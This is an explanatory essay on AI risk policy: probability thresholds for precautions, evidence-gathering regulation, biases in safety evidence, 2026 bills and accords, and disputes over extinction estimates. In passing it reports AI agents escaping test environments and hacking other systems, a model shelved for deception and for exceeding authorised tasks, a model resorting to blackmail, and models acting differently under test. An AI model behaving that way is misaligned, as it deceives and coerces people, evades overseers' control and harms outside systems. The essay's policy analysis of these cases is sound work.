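*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) responds to this paradox by treating decision theory as a tool that people can stop using when it gives absurd results. That seems right about the mugger. But someone then has to judge when the theory has failed, which cannot be determined from the formula itself. A sensible person might ignore probabilities below one in a million or one in a trillion and still take a 1% chance of extinction seriously.

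### When precautions could also cause a catastrophe

So far the loss from a false alarm has been small and predictable. The threshold rises quickly if the precaution might itself lead to disaster. Suppose the safeguard that causes a loss of 1 also has a 1% chance of causing a separate loss of 1,000. Its expected loss is now 11, and the threshold rises from about 0.1% to about 1.1%.

Larger dangers need less evidence only when one option carries most of the danger. Suppose a halt to AI development would lower the chance of extinction by AI by 2 percentage points, but raise the chance of extinction from some other cause by 1.5 points, because people would lack the AI that might have prevented it. The halt would then have a net benefit of half a point, before counting its other harms. If the second figure were 2.5, the halt would do more harm than good. Making extinction a million times worse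 would not change which option is better, because both risks would become worse by the same amount.

Price does not discuss this problem. Bengio discusses one version of it, the fear that slowing down would let China overtake the West. He replies that an uncontrolled superintelligence "would not respect any border", so everyone would lose whoever built it. Winning the race would therefore not remove the danger, but the chance of disaster might still depend on who wins. His more useful answer is that governments can fund safety research without giving up capabilities research. A measure like that carries little risk of the opposite disaster.

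When both options carry dangers, the expected-loss view works better than the strong precautionary view, because it weighs the dangers against each other instead of forbidding both options. But this requires much better estimates. In Balfour's story, Pascal hopes that the far-fetched risks of going to one shop will cancel those of going to the other. The mugger replies that they are unlikely to cancel exactly, and that the smallest difference would decide the matter. He is right about the arithmetic, but Pascal cannot find out which shop is safer. It is probably sensible to compare only the dangers that there is some specific reason to expect.

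### Probabilities that nobody can pin down

All of this assumes that someone can estimate p. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone can do so reliably for extinction by AI. If p could be anything from one in a million to 20%, a threshold of 0.1% lies inside that range, so the formula gives no answer.

Price replies that this is normal in risk management. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on either, and experts often have to turn rough judgements into imprecise, disputed probabilities. He sees no alternative when people must choose and doing nothing is one of the options.

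He is right that refusing to estimate the danger is not neutral, because a company that keeps training models is acting as though the risk were below the threshold. His comparison with the shuttle is weaker. He calls the difference one of degree, but the engineers, as he notes, had designed the system whose failure they predicted, while nobody has yet built the superintelligence that people worry about.

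Price's two replies also depend on each other. AI escapes Pascal's mugging only if the probability of disaster is not tiny, and the evidence for that consists largely of expert judgements, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not trust. Bengio concedes that experts' estimates are not enough on their own to drive policy, though he thinks they "send an important signal" because experts' intuitions are worth listening to. He relies more on the argument that a superintelligence is plausible and could acquire dangerous goals, which leaves open whether such an argument can support a numerical probability.

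Rough estimates can be good enough for some decisions, because applying the formula only requires knowing whether the probability is above or below the threshold. If everyone in a dispute puts the probability between 1% and 20%, they can all support a safeguard with a threshold of 0.1%, but they will disagree about one with a threshold of 10%. Uncertainty about the probability is therefore a much better objection to expensive measures than to cheap ones.

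### Which policy the threshold would justify

Each measure against a danger has its own probability threshold, just as Jeffrey's vaccine required a different probability for children than for monkeys. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 and governments can choose between four measures. Society pays for each one whether or not the danger is real, and each removes only part of the danger. A measure is worth taking if the probability that the danger is real exceeds the measure's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. All the figures here are invented.

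| Measure | Cost | Share of the danger it removes | Threshold | Expected net gain if the danger is 7% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents | 0.05 | 2% | 0.25% | 1.35 |
| Testing before release | 1 | 20% | 0.5% | 13 |
| Temporary halt | 20 | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| Permanent ban | 300 | 90% | 33% | −237 |

At a probability of 7%, the evidence is strong enough to justify every measure except the ban. Testing is still a better choice than the temporary halt, because it removes half as much of the danger for a twentieth of the cost. The halt becomes the better choice only above 9.5%, so someone at 7% and someone who shared Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% would choose different measures without either making a mistake in reasoning. "Big bang, low bar" implies that both should take the danger seriously, but not which measure they should support.

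The ranking also depends heavily on the share of the danger removed, because halving a measure's effectiveness doubles its threshold. Yet people argue much more about the probability of extinction than about whether a given law would reduce it. Someone who proposes a ban should therefore give evidence that it would work, even to people who already accept the danger.

Probability also does not settle what a government may fairly do to a particular company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a puzzle in which 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard, and nobody can tell which one took no part. Any prisoner chosen at random is 99% likely to be guilty, but most people feel that this is not enough to convict him without evidence about him in particular. Safety rules differ from punishments, and governments quarantine travellers on much weaker grounds than they imprison them.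 Still, a developer who faces a halt because of what AI in general might do can reasonably ask for evidence about its own system. The formula also assumes that people must choose now, so it leaves out anything they could gain by waiting to learn more.

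## The view that the first rules should gather evidence

People can use the threshold formula to decide what to do on the evidence they already have, or they can first spend resources to learn more. Those who hold the evidence-gathering view want governments to start with rules that produce evidence.

### What a test is worth

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000, and halting development would prevent it but cause a loss of 100. Halting is justified only if the probability of catastrophe without a halt is above 10%. If people put that probability at 5%, continuing has the lower expected loss, 50. But suppose researchers can run a test that uses resources worth 1. It detects a real danger 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no danger. A positive result would raise the probability to about 30%, enough to justify halting, and a negative result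 would lower it to about 1%. A government that halted development only after a positive result would have an expected loss of 24.5, including the resources used for the test, which is about half the expected loss without testing.

If the halt cost 300, though, it would be justified only if the probability were above 30%, and a positive result would raise the probability only to 29.6%. The government would carry on whatever the test showed, so the test would be a waste of money, because evidence is worth buying only if some result would change what people do.

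### Why the evidence is skewed

The calculation also assumes that someone runs the test and reports the result honestly. Casper and colleagues doubt that developers will do this unprompted. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and management decisions behind it, so other developers could not learn from them.

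The risk of lawsuits gives companies another reason to keep quiet about dangers. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice against writing them down, because an opposing lawyer can show the documents to a jury. They cite a 1981 case that Ford lost after its employees had discussed a risk in writing. An engineer who emails a manager about a flaw may therefore be creating evidence against the company. The American chemicals law of 1976 similarly discouraged testing.

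The tests that developers do publish can mislead. Researchers found that many benchmarks (standardised tests) meant to measure whether AI systems are harmless mostly measured how capable they were. A better score could therefore mean that a model was more capable rather than safer. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, adds that models, like mice, may behave differently outside the laboratory. He also cites reports that Meta submitted a specially tuned model to a benchmark and released a different one.

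Researchers' interests also affect what they look for. Abeba Birhane and colleagues analysed 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019 and found that the papers' authors cared overwhelmingly about performance. According to Hiscott, only 2% of the papers mentioned any possible harm. Most researchers also come from a few countries, so a team that tests a model for racial bias as Americans understand it may not think to test for caste bias in India.

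Most of these biases make AI look safer than it is, but some make it look more dangerous. Journalists are more likely to cover a model that threatened someone than a thousand that behaved well, and a safety researcher who finds nothing alarming may struggle to publish. It is therefore uncertain whether the evidence overall understates or overstates the risk, which is a reason to collect evidence more systematically.

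### Rules about how and rules about what

Casper and colleagues divide regulation into two kinds. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their AI systems, while process rules limit how they do it. For food, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Casper and colleagues think limited evidence is a reason to pass process rules sooner, even where it justifies postponing substantive ones.

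They propose 15 goals, nearly all about producing or sharing information. Developers would register their most advanced models with the government, assess the risks themselves, and have an independent body assess them too. They would report serious incidents, document how they could shut a model down, and keep monitoring it after release. Employees who reported violations would have legal protection. Courts could compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, which would expose developers that had barely looked for dangers and weaken the incentive to write nothing down.

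In February 2025, Casper and colleagues checked seven jurisdictions against the list. The EU fully met nine of the goals and partly met five, while Britain met only one, by having a government institute for AI safety. None of the seven fully required independent risk assessments.

Casper and colleagues also defend rules that apply only to models above a certain cost or amount of computing power. Newsom objected to such a threshold in SB 1047, and they agree that size is a poor guide to danger. But if the only duty is to register, a badly chosen threshold just makes some companies fill in unnecessary forms. Casper and colleagues call this harm "practically negligible" beside the dangers of AI. Registering a model does not remove those dangers, however, so they should compare the paperwork with how much registration would reduce them, which is harder to estimate. Registration would probably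 still be justified, because it takes companies little effort.

The distinction between process rules and substantive rules is useful but not always clear. A duty to test a model before release looks like a process rule, but it also enforces a substantive rule if the developer may not release a model that fails.

### Who gains from doubt and who gains from alarm

Casper and colleagues suspect the motives of some people who ask for more evidence. Drawing on *Merchants of Doubt*, by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, they describe how industries delayed action on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change by funding biased science and insisting that nobody knew enough to act. In December 1953, for example, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence against smoking. They decided to say that more research was needed rather than attack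 the findings directly.

To show how familiar this sounds, Casper and colleagues print three unattributed quotations and ask readers to guess who said what. In one, a cancer doctor tells Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In another, from 1990, the physicist Fred Singer calls the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The third comes from the letter that Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote against SB 1047. Their similarity proves little, because someone with honest doubts about a harmless product would use the same words.

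S. J. Green, head of research at British American Tobacco in the 1960s and 1970s, helped run its campaign of delay and later regretted it. He concluded that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" goes too far, because Frances Kelsey also demanded scientific evidence, and her demand kept thalidomide off the American market. Companies could sell cigarettes by default, so the same demand protected the product instead of the public.

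A better test of sincerity is whether people who ask for more evidence will help to collect it. Casper and colleagues complain that the 2024 article by Bommasani and others did not disclose the business ties of five of its seventeen authors. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and Together.ai. A note added in October 2024 disclosed that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Readers should have known about these ties. But the article favoured making developers disclose more, and most of its authors, unlike the tobacco companies, later pressed for rules that produce evidence.

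Ties to industry are also too common to show which researchers are honest. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a few leading universities that found 88% of the AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken money from them. Among faculty who worked on ethics, the figure was 97%.

Kayser-Bril (2026), who works for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, makes nearly the opposite accusation in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives talk up the risk of extinction to distract governments from the harm their companies' products already do. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and worrying about discrimination and deepfakes. That March, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. By September, the president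 of the European Commission was repeating the industry's warning about extinction and praising voluntary rules that the companies had designed. On this account, the warning makes present harms seem small and the companies seem like the only ones able to control AI.

The sequence of events fits this account, but it also fits a simpler one, in which politicians became alarmed because they had just seen from ChatGPT what AI could do. The companies did not invent the fear, since Yudkowsky was writing about the danger long before any of them sold a chatbot. Kayser-Bril does not claim to have found a secret plan, and thinks the executives more likely noticed that the story was effective.

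There is better evidence that companies which warn about AI don't always want strict laws. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than a bill already before Congress and thought it might even make the release of a dangerous model harder to stop. Hashim read the draft as Anthropic putting its business interests above its concern for safety, though the company may have had other reasons for it.

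None of this settles whether AI is dangerous. If a company would call its product dangerously powerful whether or not it was, its statement isn't evidence either way, and the probability of danger still depends on the other evidence. A motive is a reason to give someone's word less weight, but not to believe the opposite. Tobacco executives were wrong because smoking causes cancer, which researchers showed by comparing smokers with non-smokers. The researchers would have found the same thing if the executives had been sincere.

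People who distrust the companies can therefore still want regulation. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) calls the executives' warnings a "misdirection play" meant to delay government oversight, but he still wants Congress to start with small, concrete rules, partly to prepare for more drastic ones. The 15 goals also avoid much of the problem that worries Kayser-Bril, because they don't depend on which danger people take seriously. A duty to report incidents can cover a model that discriminates against job applicants as well as one that escapes from a test.

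### Agreeing on the response in advance

Even after the evidence is gathered, a developer and a critic could read the same test report and each conclude that it supports their side. An if-then commitment, which ties a measure to a finding in advance, can prevent this if it also specifies who runs the test, who judges the result, and how soon the measure must take effect. For example, a developer might promise that if outside testers get a model to break into a well-defended network in more than one attempt in ten, it will keep the model off the internet until the testers approve its safeguards.

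People who disagree about the danger can both accept such a promise. If the measure would cost 100, a sceptic who sees a 2% chance of triggering it expects to lose only 2. Someone who puts the chance at 60% expects to lose 60 but thinks the protection is worth it. The promise also makes the test worth running, because a positive result will change what happens.

A developer will sometimes act on the results of its own tests, as OpenAI did in September 2026. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

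Giving up a release costs money, so OpenAI's decision to do so is better evidence that it takes the problem seriously than warnings from its executives. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, and it could have lowered the standard without breaking an American law. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt development, which shows that companies may abandon such promises when keeping them would mean falling behind their rivals. An if-then commitment is more reliable when someone outside the company can enforce it.

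### Who must show what in 2026

After the fight over SB 1047, American states turned from liability to disclosure. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared bills in California, New York and Michigan, and found that all three would require major developers to publish their safety protocols. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should publish such plans and follow them.

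Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself and restrict their access to the market, as The Next Web reported that month. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers must produce evidence, but they do not need the Commission's approval before a release, and the Commission has to make the case for a restriction.

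On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month, because their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Act does not apply to one of the few kinds of serious incident that have already happened.

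The United States has a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

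On 3 December the signatories agreed that by the end of the month each company must have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that there is no penalty for missing the deadline. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

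An outside auditor can find things that a company would rather not publish. But each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Two weeks before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups told Senate leaders that audits must be "both mandatory and conducted independently", but the accord does not fully meet either condition.

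Three bills in Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The bills differ in what developers must show and who checks it.

| | Status in early December 2026 | What developers must show | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
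| EU AI Act | In force | That they assess and reduce serious risks | The Commission |
| White House accord | Signed, but voluntary | That they have internal safety controls | Auditors the companies hire |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill, not passed | Evaluation results, with no binding federal safety standard | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Bill, not passed | Enough to win approval before release | Independent verification organisations |
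| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | That models meet government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the companies |

FRONTIER is closest to the evidence-gathering view. MONITOR, from Senator Adam Schiff, would treat a new model much like a new drug, so the developer would have to persuade someone as well as produce evidence. Under SAFE, evaluators would test models even before a company used them internally, which could catch dangers that a rule about sales would miss. Representative Celeste Maloy, its only Republican sponsor, said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

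SAFE would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm outsiders, and would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but worry that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost immediately.

A more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, is the clearest example of a rule meant to produce evidence. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would direct a government AI centre to track how far AI systems can develop their successors by themselves. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development.

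A law's definition of an incident also affects how much anyone can learn from incidents. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares state laws with the draft Great American AI Act, the source of the first version of FRONTIER. Under the draft, an event can be a critical safety incident even if nobody has been harmed. Airlines learn a great deal from near collisions, and AI regulators could learn from near misses in the same way. But the draft leaves out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls, though these may be among the most useful warnings.

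None of the bills is law. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The sponsors of SAFE have not yet formally introduced it. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to start again.

### Whether reporting duties grow

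Developers fear that officials will use the information they collect to justify tighter rules. Casper and colleagues accept that this happens and can harm an industry. They reply that information restricts nobody by itself, and that if lawmakers pass a stricter law after reading the reports, it will be because they found the evidence persuasive. Hiscott adds that going from process rules to heavy restrictions would take new legislation.

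Recent American history partly supports the developers. In 2025 California mainly required disclosure, and by December 2026 members of Congress had proposed three ways to block a model. But when Jacobs presented SAFE, she pointed to models that had broken out of tests and hacked other companies, not to anything in the developers' safety reports. Those incidents probably did more to change lawmakers' minds than the reporting requirements did.

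Hiscott's assurance also doesn't hold for a law like SAFE, which would give one agency the power to evaluate models and limit how fast their capabilities grow. The agency could move from gathering evidence to restricting development without another vote. Lawmakers who want to reassure developers could put those powers in separate laws, though that would slow the response to a real danger.

Incident reports are biased because they record only harm. Nobody files one when a model helps a doctor find a tumour. An official who reads nothing else will come to think AI does more harm than good, even if it doesn't. A government gathering evidence to decide on restrictions needs to measure the benefits too.

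The other common objection is that reporting duties burden small companies. Casper and colleagues answer that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to take the most demanding steps on the list, such as risk assessments. That is a good answer for those three companies but not for a start-up. If a yearly audit cost $500,000, it would take 1% of revenue at a company earning $50 million, but only 0.005% at one earning $10 billion.

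Lawmakers have mostly dealt with this by exempting small developers or asking less of them. The July version of FRONTIER based its requirements on a developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes one of its sponsors, Representative Scott Franklin, as saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". The draft Great American AI Act set the line at $50 million in revenue. This protects start-ups, but revenue is an even worse guide to danger than the cost of training a model. Under the draft, a company that earned $40 million and built something dangerous would not count as a frontier developer.

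## Whether an argument can count as evidence before any harm

Lawmakers wrote the bills of 2026 before any AI had caused a catastrophe, so the case for them rests partly on arguments about systems that nobody has built. Critics often call such arguments speculative. They may mean that nobody has observed the harm, that no test could refute the claim, that the claim depends on too many premises, or that the wrong people are making it. An argument can deserve one of these complaints without deserving the others.

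### Harm that nobody has observed

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) concluded that existential risk from AI was still "a speculative hypothesis amplified by a speculative financial bubble", not a demonstrated probability. A bubble would be weak evidence against the risk, because investors can overpay for a technology that works, as many did when they lost fortunes on British railways in the 1840s. Still, nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. Researchers have since had a real escape to study, in the Hugging Face attack, but it did not endanger humanity.

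Scientists estimate the chance that an asteroid will end civilisation, though nobody has seen one do so, and even Narayanan and Kapoor accept the method. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy rises, so they can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. We can therefore credibly estimate the probability of a harm nobody has observed if a well-tested theory connects it to things people have observed. AI researchers have no such theory. They can count incidents in which a model misbehaved, but they do not know how that number relates to the chance of a catastrophe.

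People also say "there is no evidence" when nobody has looked. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, complains that early in the coronavirus outbreak, doctors reassured people that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between humans, when nobody had yet done a study. Failing to find something counts against its existence only if the search would probably have found it.

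### Claims that no test could refute

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it. Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's book fails this test. They want its theory to predict something about existing models, and agree that asking to see a hostile superintelligence would be unreasonable.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that training gives AIs strange aims of their own. Their evidence includes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and antisemitism are human behaviour, so these cases fit a theory of human drives better than one of alien drives. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that a model's friendly behaviour is little evidence of friendly aims, because its developer trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues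 object that this is like suspecting a coworker who brings in homemade cookies of planning to poison the office. They say the theory is possible, but nobody should believe it without some specific reason.

It can be fair to give bad behaviour more weight than good behaviour. Suppose a model would give a friendly answer 98% of the time if its aims were good and 95% of the time if it were hiding bad ones. One friendly answer barely changes the odds that its aims are bad, but one hostile answer multiplies them by 2.5, because a hostile answer has a 5% chance if the aims are bad and a 2% chance if they are good. A hundred independent friendly answers, however, would cut the odds by a factor of about 22. Much of the dispute is about whether the answers are independent. A model that was hiding its aims would hide them in every conversation, so a million friendly answers might be little more evidence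 than one.

The complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares explain events only after they happen is harder to answer. Barnett and colleagues say the two did not predict language models or how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, and then said their theory had allowed for both.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where the essay was also posted, wrote that many arguments about AI risk are "necessarily logical rather than empirical", because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. The commenter added that when researchers do produce it in a laboratory, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. This is a fair point, but a logical argument is only as believable as its premises, and those are claims about the world. For example, researchers can already check whether models behave differently when they detect that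 they are being tested.

Another commenter thought the argument about alien aims was a distraction. A superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too, so it hardly matters whether a model's faults look human. This is a better reply because it reaches the same conclusion without the claim that Barnett and colleagues attack.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that developers made models more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 by releasing them, noticing problems and fixing them. They predict that this will continue, because they expect AI to go through a long stage in which it can resist control sometimes but not always. They compare an AI at that stage to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world. If they are right, serious failures should show up early and people should manage to correct them. The Hugging Face attack fits the prediction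 that failures will show up early, and the next few years will test whether people can correct them.

### Long chains of premises

A story can sound plausible at every step and still be unlikely as a whole. Suppose a catastrophe requires that someone builds a superintelligence, that it has aims nobody intended, that people fail to stop it, and that it then does something disastrous. If each step has a 50% chance and the steps are independent, the chance of all four is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%.

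But these premises are not independent. If an AI is a superintelligence with aims of its own, people are more likely to fail to stop it. Suppose each premise has a 50% chance when considered alone, but each later one has an 80% chance once the earlier ones hold. The total is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 26%. Dependence can also lower the total. If early failures frighten governments into acting, badly behaved AI makes it more likely that people will stop the next one. With a 30% chance for each later premise, the total is about 1.4%. Anyone who multiplies the probabilities of premises should therefore use the probability of each one given that all the earlier ones are true.

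The four premises also describe only one route to disaster. People might, for instance, use AI to design a pandemic without any AI having aims of its own. If there were five independent routes, each with a 6.25% chance, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 28%. The routes would probably share a premise, such as somebody building very capable AI. If that premise has a 50% chance, and each route then has an independent 12.5% chance, the chance of at least one disaster is about 24%.

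A sceptic can make almost any forecast look unlikely by dividing it into more steps, since ten steps at 80% each come to about 11%. Someone who wants a large figure can keep listing routes to catastrophe. The prediction that all will go well also depends on many premises, because every one of those routes has to be avoided. So the number of premises is a reason to check the arithmetic, and sometimes to lower an estimate a great deal, but it is rarely enough to dismiss the argument, since even 6.25% is a very high chance of a catastrophe.

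### People who are easy to dismiss

Price quotes a 2023 *Washington Post* article in which critics said that warnings about AI "sound closer to a religion than research". Barnett and colleagues likewise call Yudkowsky and Soares's method theological, meaning that the two reason at length about all-powerful beings that do not exist.

The difference matters because readers can check an argument's premises and reasoning themselves, whoever wrote it. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is testimony, so readers have to consider whether he is well informed and honest. Price advises decision makers to ignore attacks on the character of people who give warnings, unless the attacks bear on their credibility. He also points out that safety experts often say things that others do not want to hear, because that is their job.

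In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed the literature on existential risk from AI. They searched two large academic databases in September 2024, found 188 separate items, and ended up with 81 peer-reviewed papers. They concluded that many of the papers never properly defined artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that some assumed machines would become conscious without showing how this could happen. Almost none discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment, data centres and politics. Several calculated probabilities, but Bareis and colleagues suspect that the numbers mainly make the papers look precise.

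These are good reasons to distrust many of the 81 papers, but weaker reasons to dismiss the danger, because an AI does not have to be conscious to break into a computer network. Bareis and colleagues also left out blogs, books and commentaries, which they acknowledge dominate the debate. Their method was a reasonable way to judge the academic literature, but it excluded some of the most influential arguments on both sides. Their advice to look at the material conditions of AI is sound, but following it could raise an estimate of the danger as well as lower it, since heavy investment would bring a superintelligence closer and a shortage of chips would delay it.

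### Extraordinary claims and ordinary priors

Sagan's maxim, which Cantrill applied to extinction by AI, makes most sense as a claim about prior probabilities. The less likely a claim is before the evidence is considered, the stronger that evidence has to be. But no single piece of evidence has to be extraordinary. Ten independent observations, each only twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, together multiply the odds by 1,024, which raises a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 to about an even chance.

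Someone who quotes the maxim should therefore state their prior and the reason for it. The philosopher David Thorstad gives a reason in one of the papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed. He asks for extraordinary evidence for the claim that AI will improve itself until it exceeds humans by as much as humans exceed mice. He argues that this would require very fast growth for a long time, whereas he sees hardware progress slowing and research becoming less productive.

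*Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), by Holden Karnofsky, defends forecasts of AI that could automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He put the chance of such AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100, and the chance that this would prove to be the most important century in history at 15% to 30%. He accepted that "that's too wild" was a reasonable first reaction, and thought that people who react this way usually have some reference class in mind. He examined several ways of choosing a prior, and the results depend enormously on which reference class is used.

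| Reference class | Claim | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All centuries of the human past, plus a future of equal length | This century is the most important | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| All centuries, if civilisation lasts for billions of years | This century is the most important | Less than 1 in 10 million |
| The next 1,000 centuries, if a galaxy-wide civilisation begins in one of them | This century is the most important | About 1 in 1,000 |
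| Attempts to build AI since 1956 | AGI arrives by 2036 | About 8% |
| Attempts to build AI since 1956 | AGI arrives by 2100 | About 20% |

The figures based on attempts since 1956 come from an Open Philanthropy report, which adapts an old puzzle about how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow. In the simplest version, if something has failed to happen for N years, the chance that it happens in the next m years is m / (N + m + 1). By 2021 people had been trying to build AGI for about 65 years, so the chance of success in the next 15 would be 15/81, or about 19%. If they had been trying for 5,000 years, it would be 0.3%. A few decades of failure are therefore only weak evidence that something is impossible. The report assumes a lower initial chance of success than this formula does, but it also accounts for growth in the number of researchers and in computing power.

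Economic history likewise supports conflicting forecasts. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, which makes a sudden change look unlikely. But growth has accelerated over thousands of years, and extending that trend implies explosive growth between 2043 and 2065.

Karnofsky's forecasts no longer look wild. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from that April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it by 2050. On the same condition, superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, expected it by 2047. Combining the experts' answers gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, close to Karnofsky's 50% by 2060, although the survey defined AGI differently. His figure for 2036 may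 have been too low. The survey also asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and the median answers were between three and four hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had passed three hours. 80,000 Hours' review of AGI forecasts, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years, though no group seemed especially reliable.

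All of this concerns whether powerful AI will arrive. The prior probability of catastrophe has to be estimated from a separate reference class, because a high prior for arrival does not imply a high prior for catastrophe.

### Whether anyone can put a number on extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is no suitable reference class for extinction by AI. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the crashes of similar drivers. For extinction by AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people, but none of these is evidence about whether someone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Forecasters also lack a reliable theory like the one used to calculate asteroid risk. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

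Narayanan and Kapoor show that a forecaster's good track record doesn't justify trusting their estimates of rare events. Someone with an excellent record on elections and wars could still be very wrong about the risk of extinction. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they are asked about. One always reports it, while the other never gives a figure below 1%, and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. It would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% confident of seeing the honest forecaster score better.

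They also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Still, they see some use for forecasts of AI's progress on particular tasks, because those events happen often enough for forecasters to build a track record.

Their argument gives governments good reason not to base a law on the difference between a 3% risk and a 6% risk, and to choose policies that would help across a range of possible risks, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. It also counts against very low figures, as does Gold's complaint that nobody has a record of predicting extinction.

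The economist Tyler Cowen went further in 2023, writing on his blog, *Marginal Revolution*, that nobody could foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody had foreseen those of the printing press or fossil fuels. He called extinction "a distant possibility, just like every other future", and concluded that society should "take the plunge". In reply, Alexander gave the name "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" to the argument that everything will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen.

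Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship 100 miles long heading for Earth. Nobody knows what it will do, and that uncertainty wouldn't reassure anyone. Listing 100 things the aliens might want, from buying uranium to converting people to their religion, does not show that the chance of their killing everyone is 1%. That estimate assumes every item is equally likely, and a sceptic could halve it by listing another 100.

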